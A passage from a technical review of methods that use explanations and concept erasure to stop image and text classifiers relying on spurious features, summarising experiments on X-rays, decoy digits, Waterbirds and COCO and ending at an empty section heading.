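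They then built two harder tests from real chest X-rays. In the first, the model had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the healthy training patients came from one collection while 90% of the sick ones came from another. In the second, the model had to detect pneumonia, and the diagnosis was correlated with whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. They reversed both correlations in the test data.

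Two of their corrections, the penalty of Ross and colleagues and GradMask, penalised input gradients outside the region that an expert had marked as relevant. GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Two others compared the network's activations for an image with its activations for a copy in which the pixels outside the region were shuffled. ActDiff penalised the distance between the two sets of activations. The adversarial method trained a second network to tell them apart and trained the first network to prevent this. As a control, the team trained an ordinary network on the shuffled images alone. This control used the expert's masks but no explanation penalty.

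In the table, "overlap" is the area shared by the expert's region and the pixels with the highest integrated-gradients scores, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
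| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

The team also trained on versions of the data without the correlations, to show how much performance a correction could recover. On these, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 for hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. No correction matched that result for hearts, and the control without an explanation penalty had the highest average. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its heat maps moved further from the region the expert marked. Across individual training runs, better heat maps went with better accuracy on the synthetic crosses but not on either set of X-rays.

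The most likely reason is that the direction of the beam changes the whole image, including the lungs, so a mask that rules out everything outside the diseased area still leaves plenty of information about the beam inside it. Viviano and colleagues make this point and add that their datasets were small and their shifts extreme. The input-gradient penalty may also have been poorly tuned, since the search for settings ran for only 20 rounds. But the search used validation images in which the correlation was already reversed, an advantage many developers would not have. The researchers did not try random masks, so general regularisation could still explain part of the gains from ActDiff and GradMask.

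### Flat at the training images, steep between them

A penalty can also fail when the mask is perfect, because it acts only on the training images. Suppose that every training X-ray either has no drain (x₂ = 0) or has one (x₂ = 1), and that a model's output depends on the drain as

f(x₂) = 3x₂² − 2x₂³

The derivative is 6x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero at both 0 and 1. So an input-gradient penalty is zero on every training image, even though the output rises from 0 to 1 when a drain appears.

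In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on two-dimensional data. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes ignored the spurious coordinate near each training point but curved between the points. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also proved, for a simplified family of models, that the penalty only works well if the model is very smooth. However, a model that changes slowly everywhere also responds less to the evidence it should use.

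They propose changing the marked pixels during training instead of penalising the gradient there. For each image x with label y and mask m, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

where ℓ is the label loss and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so that ε alters only the marked pixels. The maximum runs over all changes of at most κ per pixel, and α sets the weight of the term. In the drain example, a change of 1 turns a missing drain into a visible one and reveals the reliance immediately. A change of 0.1 moves the output from 0 to only 0.028, so κ has to be large enough.

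Finding the worst change exactly is usually impossible, so Heo and colleagues tried averaging over random noise, searching for a bad change with repeated gradient steps, and calculating a guaranteed bound on the loss. They compared these methods on a harder version of Decoy MNIST. In its training images, a coloured panel fills the left or right half at random, and its colour reveals the label. In the test images, the colour belongs to a different digit.

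| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst digit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| Gradient search | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Gradient search and input-gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 |

The input-gradient penalty fully solved the version with small squares, but models trained with it alone misclassified more than a quarter of these digits. Perturbations alone did no better, apparently because there were so many spurious pixels. Heo and colleagues give a linear example with D spurious inputs that each equal the target and one intended input with noise of variance 1/K. Training with random noise gives the intended input a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10 and D = 90, this weight is 0.1, and the spurious inputs together get the other 0.9. A gradient penalty suppresses all the marked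 pixels at once, which may be why combining it with perturbations worked so much better than either method alone.

The gains on real images were smaller. In the skin-cancer dataset, where coloured patches appear only in benign images, the input-gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%, which in a clinic would mean more missed cancers. Combining the penalty with gradient search gave 69.6% on the benign images without a patch and 70.4% on the cancerous images. On the sugar-beet images of Schramowski and colleagues, with the background replaced by a constant, accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% after ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with gradient search. None of these tests used deliberately wrong masks, so they do not show how much of the improvement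 came from the masks themselves.

Later work supports the case for perturbations. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports experiments on decoy digits and decoy skin images with progressively fewer masks. Worst-group accuracy fell under the usual gradient penalties, but it fell much less under methods that, like perturbation training, control the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of each image.

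### Changing the data or marking the object

CAIPI removes a shortcut by adding edited examples, but it does not consider how many examples of each kind the dataset already contains. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SPIRE, a method that takes these counts into account. The paper's main example is a classifier trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The classifier detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in images with people but only 41.2% in images without them. Hiding the people in images that contained both changed the racket prediction 63% of the time.

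SPIRE adds and removes objects in training images until the spurious object no longer predicts the label. For example, a set of 200 training images might include 90 with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person and 90 with neither. SPIRE adds edited images until each group has 90. An earlier method that removed one object at random from each image would produce groups of 90, 55, 55 and 110. A racket would still appear in 62% of images with a person and 33% of images without one, so the correlation would remain. Edited images can also introduce a new shortcut. If grey boxes cover people only in images with rackets, the box itself predicts a racket, so SPIRE is designed to put equal numbers of edits in both classes.

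Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE with earlier corrections on eight pairs of objects, using unedited test images in which the two objects occurred independently. SPIRE was the most accurate whenever the two objects were strongly correlated in the training data. Most of the other methods, including the input-gradient penalty and CDEP, helped only when the spurious object made the label much more likely, and not when it made the label less likely, as when a cat in the picture implies that there is no tie.

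SPIRE's benefit varied a great deal. In a task that separated runways from streets, where aeroplanes were the spurious feature, average precision (how well a model ranks positive images above negative ones) rose from 48.9% to 83.2% on balanced data. On the full COCO dataset, where SPIRE had to correct 29 patterns together, the same measure rose only from 46.2% to 47.3%. SPIRE also needs a way to edit the spurious object, and for COCO it used the object outlines.

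Localisation guidance needs only a box around the intended object. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) adds a loss that rewards the model for the share of its positive attribution that falls inside the box. If the pixels inside receive a total of 3 and those outside a total of 1, the score is 3/4. Some earlier losses rewarded even attribution throughout the box, including to any background inside it. This score lets the model concentrate on the object. Rao and colleagues report that a small number of boxes improved accuracy on Waterbirds when the backgrounds changed, even though the background predicted every label in both the training and the validation images. One box rules out every spurious feature outside it, whereas using SPIRE requires knowing which object to edit. But like the masks on the pneumonia X-rays,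 a box does nothing about a spurious feature inside it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have not settled the disagreement. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that adding an explanation penalty to the label loss is a mistake in itself, because the two gradients can pull the parameters in opposite directions. Their method instead alternates between two updates. The first updates the whole network on the labels. The second adjusts a single added layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of a copy with everything except the relevant region blacked out.

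The tests used small datasets of simple drawings and bird photographs, with coloured or plain squares whose position or colour gave away the label. All the tasks had two classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. On clean test images, the input-gradient penalty beat ordinary training in only three of eight comparisons, while the new method did so in all eight. With 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats, for example, accuracy was 60.1% with ordinary training, 60.5% with the gradient penalty and 72.8% with the new method.

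On drawings without the squares, ordinary training reached 83.7% and the new method 90.3%. The squares therefore lowered ordinary training's score by about 24 points, and the new method recovered about half of that loss. The new method also helped when there was no shortcut to remove, so part of its advantage comes from learning the task better with few examples.

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) applied CAIPI, the input-gradient penalty and a combination of the two to photographs of men and women. They used outlines of the person to simulate a user who marks the background as irrelevant. Heat maps generally shifted towards the person, but accuracy fell in 20 of 22 configurations, and the largest gain was less than one percentage point. The configuration with the best overlap between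 heat map and person had an accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 74.6% before correction.

The experiment cannot show whether the model gave up a shortcut or became worse at the task, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones and probably contained the same correlations. Satriani and colleagues also report fairer results, since women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0% in the configuration with the best overlap. But the model made more errors on both groups, misclassifying about 12 men and 14 women per 100 test images before the correction and about 16 men and 18 women afterwards.

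*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes larger pretrained models, specifically vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. It avoids input gradients because they are often unreliable explanations for such models. Its tests use variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These tests measure robustness to broad changes in the images, so better results do not establish that a model has stopped using a particular feature.

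### When corrections work

A correction can only recover accuracy that the model lost by relying on the shortcut. Plumb and colleagues began with 13 pairs of objects and dropped five because models trained normally lost little or no accuracy on balanced data, even when the correlation was almost perfect. Friedrich and colleagues tried six corrections on skin-lesion images with coloured patches. None improved on the uncorrected model's test accuracy of 88.4%, although most reduced the attribution to the patches. An unnecessary correction can also do harm. ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia X-rays without a correlation.

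When the shortcut lowers accuracy, the input-gradient penalty has worked best on small, fully marked features that share no pixels with the intended evidence. The remaining evidence must also be good enough for the task. Ordinary colour photographs of sugar-beet leaves may not have met that condition, and many inputs in visual question answering did not contain the relevant object.

The developer also needs a way to choose the strength of the penalty. For the coloured panels, Heo and colleagues tuned their methods on validation images whose panels no longer matched the digit, so their best figures depend on already having some data without the correlation. Tao and Shokri instead followed Ross and colleagues' rule of thumb, which needs no such data, and their gradient penalty did worse than ordinary training in most comparisons.

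## Whether the fix holds under other explanation methods

A developer can check a correction more strictly by using an explanation method that was not used in training. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich and colleagues ran this check on the digits with grey squares. They trained networks with several of the corrections and examined each network with four explanation methods.

### The wrong-reason score

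To compare the explanations, they used a measure from their 2022 typology, the wrong-reason score. For an image X with a mask M over the grey square, it is

WR(X, M) = sum( b(norm⁺(E(X))) ⊙ M ) / sum(M)

where E(X) is the attribution map. The function norm⁺ sets negative attributions to zero and rescales the others to between 0 and 1. The function b then turns every value above a threshold into 1 and every other value into 0. Friedrich and colleagues suggest using the average pixel value over all the test maps as the threshold. The result is the share of the square that the explanation highlights. The square has 16 pixels, so if five of them exceed the threshold, the score is 5/16, or 31%.

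Because of the rescaling, the score measures how prominent the square is within the map, not how strongly it affects the output. If every attribution in an image were a hundred times smaller, the score would be the same. The score also excludes any part of the square that counts against the predicted class.

### Scores on the digits

The table gives the average scores in per cent. Each row is an explanation method, and each column is a way of training the network. The last column combines the penalties on input gradients, the Grad-CAM map and influence functions.

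| Explanation method | No correction | Input-gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Influence-function penalty | CAIPI | Three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 17.8 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 27.9 |

The input-gradient penalty cleared the squares from the maps of input gradients and integrated gradients, which are both computed from the same derivatives. Grad-CAM still highlighted 13.3% of the square and LIME 32.1%. The Grad-CAM penalty nearly cleared Grad-CAM's own maps but left integrated gradients at 21.0%. Every score in the table fell after correction, so the fix partly transferred to other explanation methods.

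The fix transferred less well on other images. On the clothing pictures, the input-gradient penalty lowered the Grad-CAM score only from 34.8% to 24.2%. On skin lesions with coloured patches, the same penalty lowered the LIME score from 63.6% to 58.9%, while CDEP, the penalty based on contextual decomposition, raised it to 67.4%.

Friedrich and colleagues propose penalising several explanations at once:

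L = L_pred + Σᵢ λᵢ Lᵢ

Here L_pred is the label loss, Lᵢ is the penalty on the i-th explanation and λᵢ is its strength. With three penalties, none of which acted on LIME, only LIME still highlighted much of the square. Test accuracy was 98.3%, about the same as with one penalty. Penalising only input gradients and Grad-CAM gave most of the benefit, lowering the Grad-CAM score to 3.1% and the LIME score to 29.6%.

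### Whether the corrected network still uses the squares

Friedrich and colleagues take the remaining scores to mean that the model still relies on wrong reasons, though they add that the explainers themselves may be unreliable. The accuracy figures point more towards unreliable explainers. With the input-gradient penalty, the network was as accurate on the test images, where the squares' shades are random, as a network trained on images without squares. It therefore can't be relying heavily on the squares, though it may still rely on them weakly.

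The results in the CAIPI column also point towards explainer error. CAIPI trains on copies with randomised squares and does not optimise any explanation. It too recovered the full accuracy, yet its Grad-CAM and LIME scores are close to those of the input-gradient penalty. Two very different corrections would produce similar scores if Grad-CAM and LIME tended to highlight part of the square whether or not the network used it. CAIPI's integrated-gradients score of 19.0% suggests that the penalty's 0.0% partly reflects training against gradients.

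On the clothing data, the Grad-CAM score ranked two networks in the wrong order. The network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty had the better score, 4.6% against 24.2%, but recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The network trained with the input-gradient penalty recovered all of it.

The network's architecture probably explains the Grad-CAM result. The network has two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters, each followed by pooling. If the pooling halves the width, as is usual, the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 cells, and each cell responds to a region of 14 × 14 pixels. The corner cell's region contains the square and part of the digit. But when Grad-CAM stretches its grid to the full 28 × 28 image, that cell covers only the 3.5 × 3.5 pixels in the corner, almost exactly where the square is. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight the square because of a pen stroke ten pixels away.

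An experiment could distinguish the explainer's errors from the corrected network's remaining reliance on the squares. A developer would train a network on digits whose squares have random shades, so that the squares don't help it identify the digit, and compute its wrong-reason scores on the same test images. If LIME highlights about 30% of the square for this network too, the corrected network's 32.1% is no sign of reliance. If LIME highlights almost none of it, the corrected network probably still uses the square. Friedrich and colleagues trained a network on digits without squares for comparison but reported only its accuracy. To detect reliance too weak to change the predicted digit, the developer should also change the shade in each test image, keep the digit and record how far the class scores move.

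*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a finer version of this control. It trains a separate classifier at each of several rates, with a coloured block revealing the class in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images. The more a classifier relies on the block, the more accuracy it loses on images without one. As this loss grows, an explanation method that tracks reliance should attribute less to the real content of the images. Applying the same design to the grey squares would show how much reliance corresponds to a LIME score of 32%.

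Earlier work covers one end of that scale. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds in front of the sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. It classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it clearly relied on them. They compared each heat map with a reference map that weighted the background by the attribution it received when no animal was present. For all 15 explanation methods, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98 (1 means identical). So these methods can detect strong reliance, but the experiment did not test whether their maps become clean once the reliance is gone.

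There is some reason to doubt that explanation methods accurately show what a model uses. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measured how much of each method's attribution fell inside the exact outline of the object in ordinary photographs. No method placed more than 60% inside the outline, while a random map would place 18% there. Some of the attribution outside the outline may be correct, because models trained on photographs often use backgrounds.

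### How two explanation methods can disagree

Explanation methods can also disagree when both have computed exactly what they should. Let x₁ be the intended feature, let x₂ be a spurious feature that is always 1 or −1, and let the model be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + tanh(5x₂)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. Because of the factor 5, tanh(5x₂) is almost flat at both values x₂ can take, 1 and −1. The derivative with respect to x₂, 5(1 − tanh²(5x₂)), is about 0.0009 at both. Yet flipping x₂ from 1 to −1 lowers the output by about 2.

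An input-gradient map would therefore look clean. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give x₂ an attribution of tanh(5) − tanh(0), or about 1, when x₂ = 1, and about −1 when x₂ = −1. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in x₂, and integrated gradients measure the effect of changing it to 0. Neither change occurs in the data. If the developer uses the same example with x₂ flipped as the baseline, integrated gradients assign x₂ the full change of about 2, but this is equivalent to flipping x₂ and comparing the outputs.

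A gradient penalty would barely affect this model, just as it missed the drain response that was flat at every training image. It can even make matters worse. If the model is x₁ + tanh(kx₂), its slope with respect to x₂ at x₂ = ±1 shrinks as k grows beyond about 0.77. Above that value, the penalty pushes k up, which increases the effect of flipping x₂.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* deals with this by penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training example:

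λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε

where m marks the irrelevant features. As with perturbation training, the neighbourhood has to be large enough. In the tanh example, ε = 0.1 raises the largest slope only to about 0.002, while ε = 1 includes x₂ = 0, where the slope is 5. The network trained on digits with the gradient penalty probably did not behave like this model, because its integrated-gradients score also fell to zero.

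### What attributions cannot guarantee

Switching to a more sophisticated explanation method does not remove the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each one gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

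The theorem concerns a developer who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by at most δ from its value in an example x. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its value in x, and some of the baseline's values lie more than δ away.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within δ of x with simple piecewise-linear behaviour further away. Moderately large neural networks usually meet this condition.

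Suppose the developer must decide between two behaviours near x, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output changes", and sees only the attributions. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the flat behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the change. Both refer to the worst case over all models with that behaviour. The theorem states that, for every decision rule,

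specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves ½ for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof shows that changing a model far from x can give the attribution any desired value without changing the model's behaviour near x. Two single-feature models illustrate this at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, where the attribution is the output at x minus the output at the baseline. The model min(1, 2x) is flat around x = 1, but its attribution is 1 − 0 = 1. The model |2x − 1| has a slope of 2 at x = 1, but its attribution is 1 − 1 = 0. A developer who used these attributions to judge whether the feature affects the output near x = 1 would be wrong about both models.

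The theorem shows that a zero from integrated gradients or SHAP does not guarantee that a network ignores a feature. It does not show that the zero is wrong for any particular network, since ordinary training may rarely produce the models in the proof. It also does not cover methods that are not complete, such as input gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that input gradients always give the right answer for a small enough δ, but the tanh example shows that this answer can be a poor guide to the effect of a larger change.

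They also tested whether real networks do better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict which features would most affect the output when changed by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so the results may be too pessimistic for features that span many pixels, such as a drain or a grey square. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some support for this by proving that attributions to groups of features can succeed on simple functions where attributions to single features fail.

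Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. If n random changes of at most δ are tried, the probability of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the effect with a probability of 92%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten pixels it is roughly 20,000. A developer who already knows the spurious feature can avoid this search by comparing images with and without a drain.

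### Text classifiers that changed only one explanation

On the digits, the remaining scores probably overstated the model's reliance. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found the opposite problem, where the trained explanation improved but the basis for the model's predictions apparently did not. They trained a language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with an extra loss that rewarded explanations matching the words people had marked as reasons for the label.

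In one version, the loss acted on attention in the top layer, the weights that layer uses to combine information from different words. In another, it acted on attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers. ALTI and DecompX, which the team did not use in training, trace each word's contribution through the layers. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a marked word receives a higher attribution than an unmarked one.

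| Explanation method | No guidance | Top-layer attention guided | Attention rollout guided, with a strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

Guiding top-layer attention more than doubled the attention score but barely changed the scores from the other explanation methods. By the top layer, the activations at each word already contain information from the rest of the sentence, so the model can attend to the marked words there while still using the unmarked ones through lower layers.

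The guided model also did slightly better on film reviews from another dataset, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 91.0 to 93.1. This is weak evidence that the model's reasons improved, because the other explanation methods showed little sign of this and the gain was small compared with the variation between training runs.

Guiding attention rollout had little effect on any explanation until Ferreira and colleagues required the explanation loss to stay below a fixed limit. Then the explanations from every method shifted towards the marked words, but the F1 score on the original test set fell from 94.4 to 91.1. A penalty on an explanation that covers the whole model seems harder to satisfy superficially. That may also be why the input-gradient penalty transferred better on the digits, since input gradients pass through every layer.

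### Agreement as a training target

Developers can train a model so that different explanation methods agree more. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a loss term that rewards agreement between input gradients and integrated gradients. They measured agreement as the share of feature pairs that two methods rank in the same order. On housing data, agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose from 56% to 79% between two methods that were not in the loss, LIME and SmoothGrad, the latter of which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

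Agreement between explanation methods would mean little if the explanations had become uninformative. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data. On electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of them among the five most important features in 11.8% of cases before the agreement training and 9.1% afterwards, so the explanations had not become less informative. But the networks were small. Two methods can also agree perfectly about a model that relies on a spurious feature, and the data contained no known spurious feature with which to test for this.

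*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) examined how explanations changed during fine-tuning in models with an AUC above 99%, and found that which architecture appeared stable depended on the attribution method. The paper recommends either checking a claim with methods that work in different ways or limiting the claim to the method used. By that standard, integrated gradients are a weak second check after a penalty on input gradients, and LIME or a test on an edited image is a better one.

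Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared cleaner maps with tests that alter the image. They trained a network on 3,064 scans from 233 patients to identify three types of brain tumour. They added a loss to encourage the Grad-CAM map to move with the image when they flipped or cropped it. The share of the map's total attribution inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

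They then removed pixels in order of attribution and recorded how quickly the network lost confidence in the class. If a map is accurate, confidence should fall quickly. The original network's maps did slightly better on this test. The new network's maps did better when the pixels were added back in the same order, and there was no difference when whole regions were removed. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so the small differences may be noise. These tests also measure only how accurately a map shows what the network relies on. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. If a network relied on those parts, a map that accurately highlighted them would still score well.

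## Where the feature goes as retraining continues

Retraining may remove a spurious feature from the activations, or it may leave the feature there in a form the developer's tool cannot detect. The second outcome is a particular risk in a retraining loop, where the developer uses the same tool to guide the training and check the result.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found an early example in classifiers of Twitter messages. They wanted the activations to reveal nothing about the writer's race, gender or age, so they trained each classifier alongside an adversary, a small network trained to predict one of these attributes from the activations. At the same time, they trained the classifier's encoder, which turns a message into activations, to make the adversary fail.

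When the task was to judge a message's sentiment and the attribute to hide was race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the same as guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its activations, with the same architecture and data as the adversary. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, compared with 64.5% without adversarial training, so the training had removed some of the information but not all of it. Across four combinations of task and attribute, the fresh classifier beat the adversary by 5.0 to 9.2 percentage points. Neither enlarging the adversary nor restarting it at intervals reliably helped. A group of five adversaries lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but no method removed all the information. The encoder is trained only against its current adversary, so that adversary's failure is weak evidence that a new one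 would also fail.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Some methods edit the activations directly instead of training against a detector. The simplest is projection. If the unit vector v represents a concept, projection replaces the activations z with z − ⟨z, v⟩v, which has no component along v.

Whether a new probe can still predict the background depends on which direction is projected out. Suppose a layer has two activations, z₁ = b + n and z₂ = n, where b is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and n is noise unrelated to the background. A linear probe can recover b exactly by computing z₁ − z₂, so it uses the direction (1, −1). But projecting out that direction leaves z₁ + z₂ = b + 2n, from which a new probe can partly predict the background. The average activations are (1, 0) for water and (−1, 0) for land, so the difference between the group means points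 along (1, 0). Projecting out this direction leaves only n.

*Null It Out* (2020) addresses the leftover information with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on the result. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that projecting out a single direction, the difference between the group means, protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

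*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which also makes the group means equal but changes the activations as little as possible on average. In the example, it subtracts b from the first activation and keeps the noise, leaving (n, n), whereas projection leaves (0, n). Once the group means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that gives the same answer for every input, but a nonlinear classifier still might.

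### Waterbirds with a perfect correlation

In November 2026, Fel and colleagues followed a penalised feature through training to find out where it went. Their paper comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in such methods succeeding. That month, IT之家's Chinese-language article *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reported that talks about selling Goodfire to OpenAI had ended without a deal. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

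The team built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds, in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. The model was DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta had pre-trained on unlabelled photographs, followed by a small network that classified the bird. All of its parameters could change during training. The team estimated the background direction from the 128 paired images described earlier. The test set contained another 256 birds, again each on both backgrounds.

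A penalty on the encoder's final activations raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution used. The training labels cannot explain this gain, because the background predicts them as well as the bird does. The extra information came from the paired images, in which the background changes and the bird stays the same.

The two-activation example helps explain why the difference between the means worked better for the penalty than a probe's direction. A classifier with no weight along the probe's direction, (1, −1), can still compute b + 2n and so rely on the background, while one with no weight along the difference between the means, (1, 0), can use only n. With DINOv2 frozen, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalty used the difference between the means and about 80% when it used a probe's direction.

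Fel and colleagues then measured how well various probes could detect the background. They used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of the X-ray classifiers. Here it measures how well a probe ranks water backgrounds above land ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

With the gradient penalty, the AUROC of the original background direction stayed near 1. The model still encoded the background but relied on it much less. With the most accurate penalties, the AUROC fell towards 0.5. This could be because the encoder now represents the background along another direction, represents it in a way that no linear probe can detect, or no longer represents it. Fel and colleagues call all of these changes circumvention. The term fits less well if the encoder no longer represents the background, because the model then cannot use it.

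### Re-encoding along a new direction

When the team kept the penalty fixed on the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the direction that represented the background gradually turned away from the penalised one. Without a penalty, the background direction barely moved. To explain this, Fel and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear model in which projection removes the feature's direction completely and is the limit of a very strong penalty.

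Let x₁ be the intended feature and x₂ the spurious one. The first layer produces activations z = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂, where the vectors u₁ and u₂ represent the two features. The second layer has weights w. The developer projects out a unit vector a and continues training.

1. Removing a from the activations has the same effect on the output as removing it from w. Let w′ = w − ⟨w, a⟩a be what remains of the weights. The prediction is then ŷ = x₁⟨w′, u₁⟩ + x₂⟨w′, u₂⟩.
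2. Let δ = ŷ − y be the error on an example and ½δ² the loss. If u₂ changes by a small amount d, the prediction changes by x₂⟨w′, d⟩ and the loss by about δx₂⟨w′, d⟩. Averaged over the examples, the gradient of the loss with respect to u₂ is therefore E[δx₂]w′.
3. Gradient descent moves parameters against the gradient, so u₂ moves in proportion to −E[δx₂]w′.
4. Suppose that before the projection the model correctly predicted y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and that the projection removed exactly the second term. The error is now δ = −β₂x₂. If x₂² averages 1, then E[δx₂] = −β₂, and u₂ starts to move in proportion to β₂w′.

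This result is part of the paper's Proposition 1. The vector w′ has no component along a, so the projection does not block the new copy of the feature. The model also starts rebuilding the feature at full speed, because the initial rate does not depend on how much of the new copy already exists. The old copy along a receives no gradient, so it does not change.

For example, let u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and w = (1, 1), so that the model correctly predicts x₁ + x₂. Projecting out a = (0, 1) leaves w′ = (1, 0) and the prediction x₁. After one training step of size 0.1, u₂ is (0.1, 1) and the prediction is x₁ + 0.1x₂. If the features are uncorrelated and w stays fixed, each step restores a tenth of the reliance on x₂ that is still missing. The model regains 65% of that reliance within 10 steps and more than 99% within 50.

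Many networks used in practice are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total. Fel and colleagues proved that in these networks, every block below the projection receives the same push to rebuild the feature.

The model rebuilds less of its reliance on x₂ when x₂ is correlated with x₁, the intended feature, because it can recover some of its lost accuracy by relying more on x₁. Under simplifying assumptions, the model first quickly increases its reliance on both features, then slowly shifts back towards x₂. For a correlation of 0.95, stopping between these phases leaves the model with 53% of its original reliance on x₂ and only 2.1% of the extra loss that the projection caused. As the correlation approaches 1, the slow phase lengthens without limit and reliance on x₂ settles at half its original level. This may be one reason even a fixed penalty helped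 on Waterbirds, where the correlation was perfect.

The new copy can also become entangled with the intended feature, because it grows along w′, the direction the second layer already uses for x₁. In the example, u₂ ends up at (1, 1). A developer who finds the feature again and projects out (1, 1) removes everything w = (1, 1) can use, so the output becomes zero for every input. Fel and colleagues saw milder entanglement on Waterbirds when they refitted LEACE at every training step. The cosine between the background and bird directions in DINOv2 rose from 0.04 to 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

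### Erasure from the encoder

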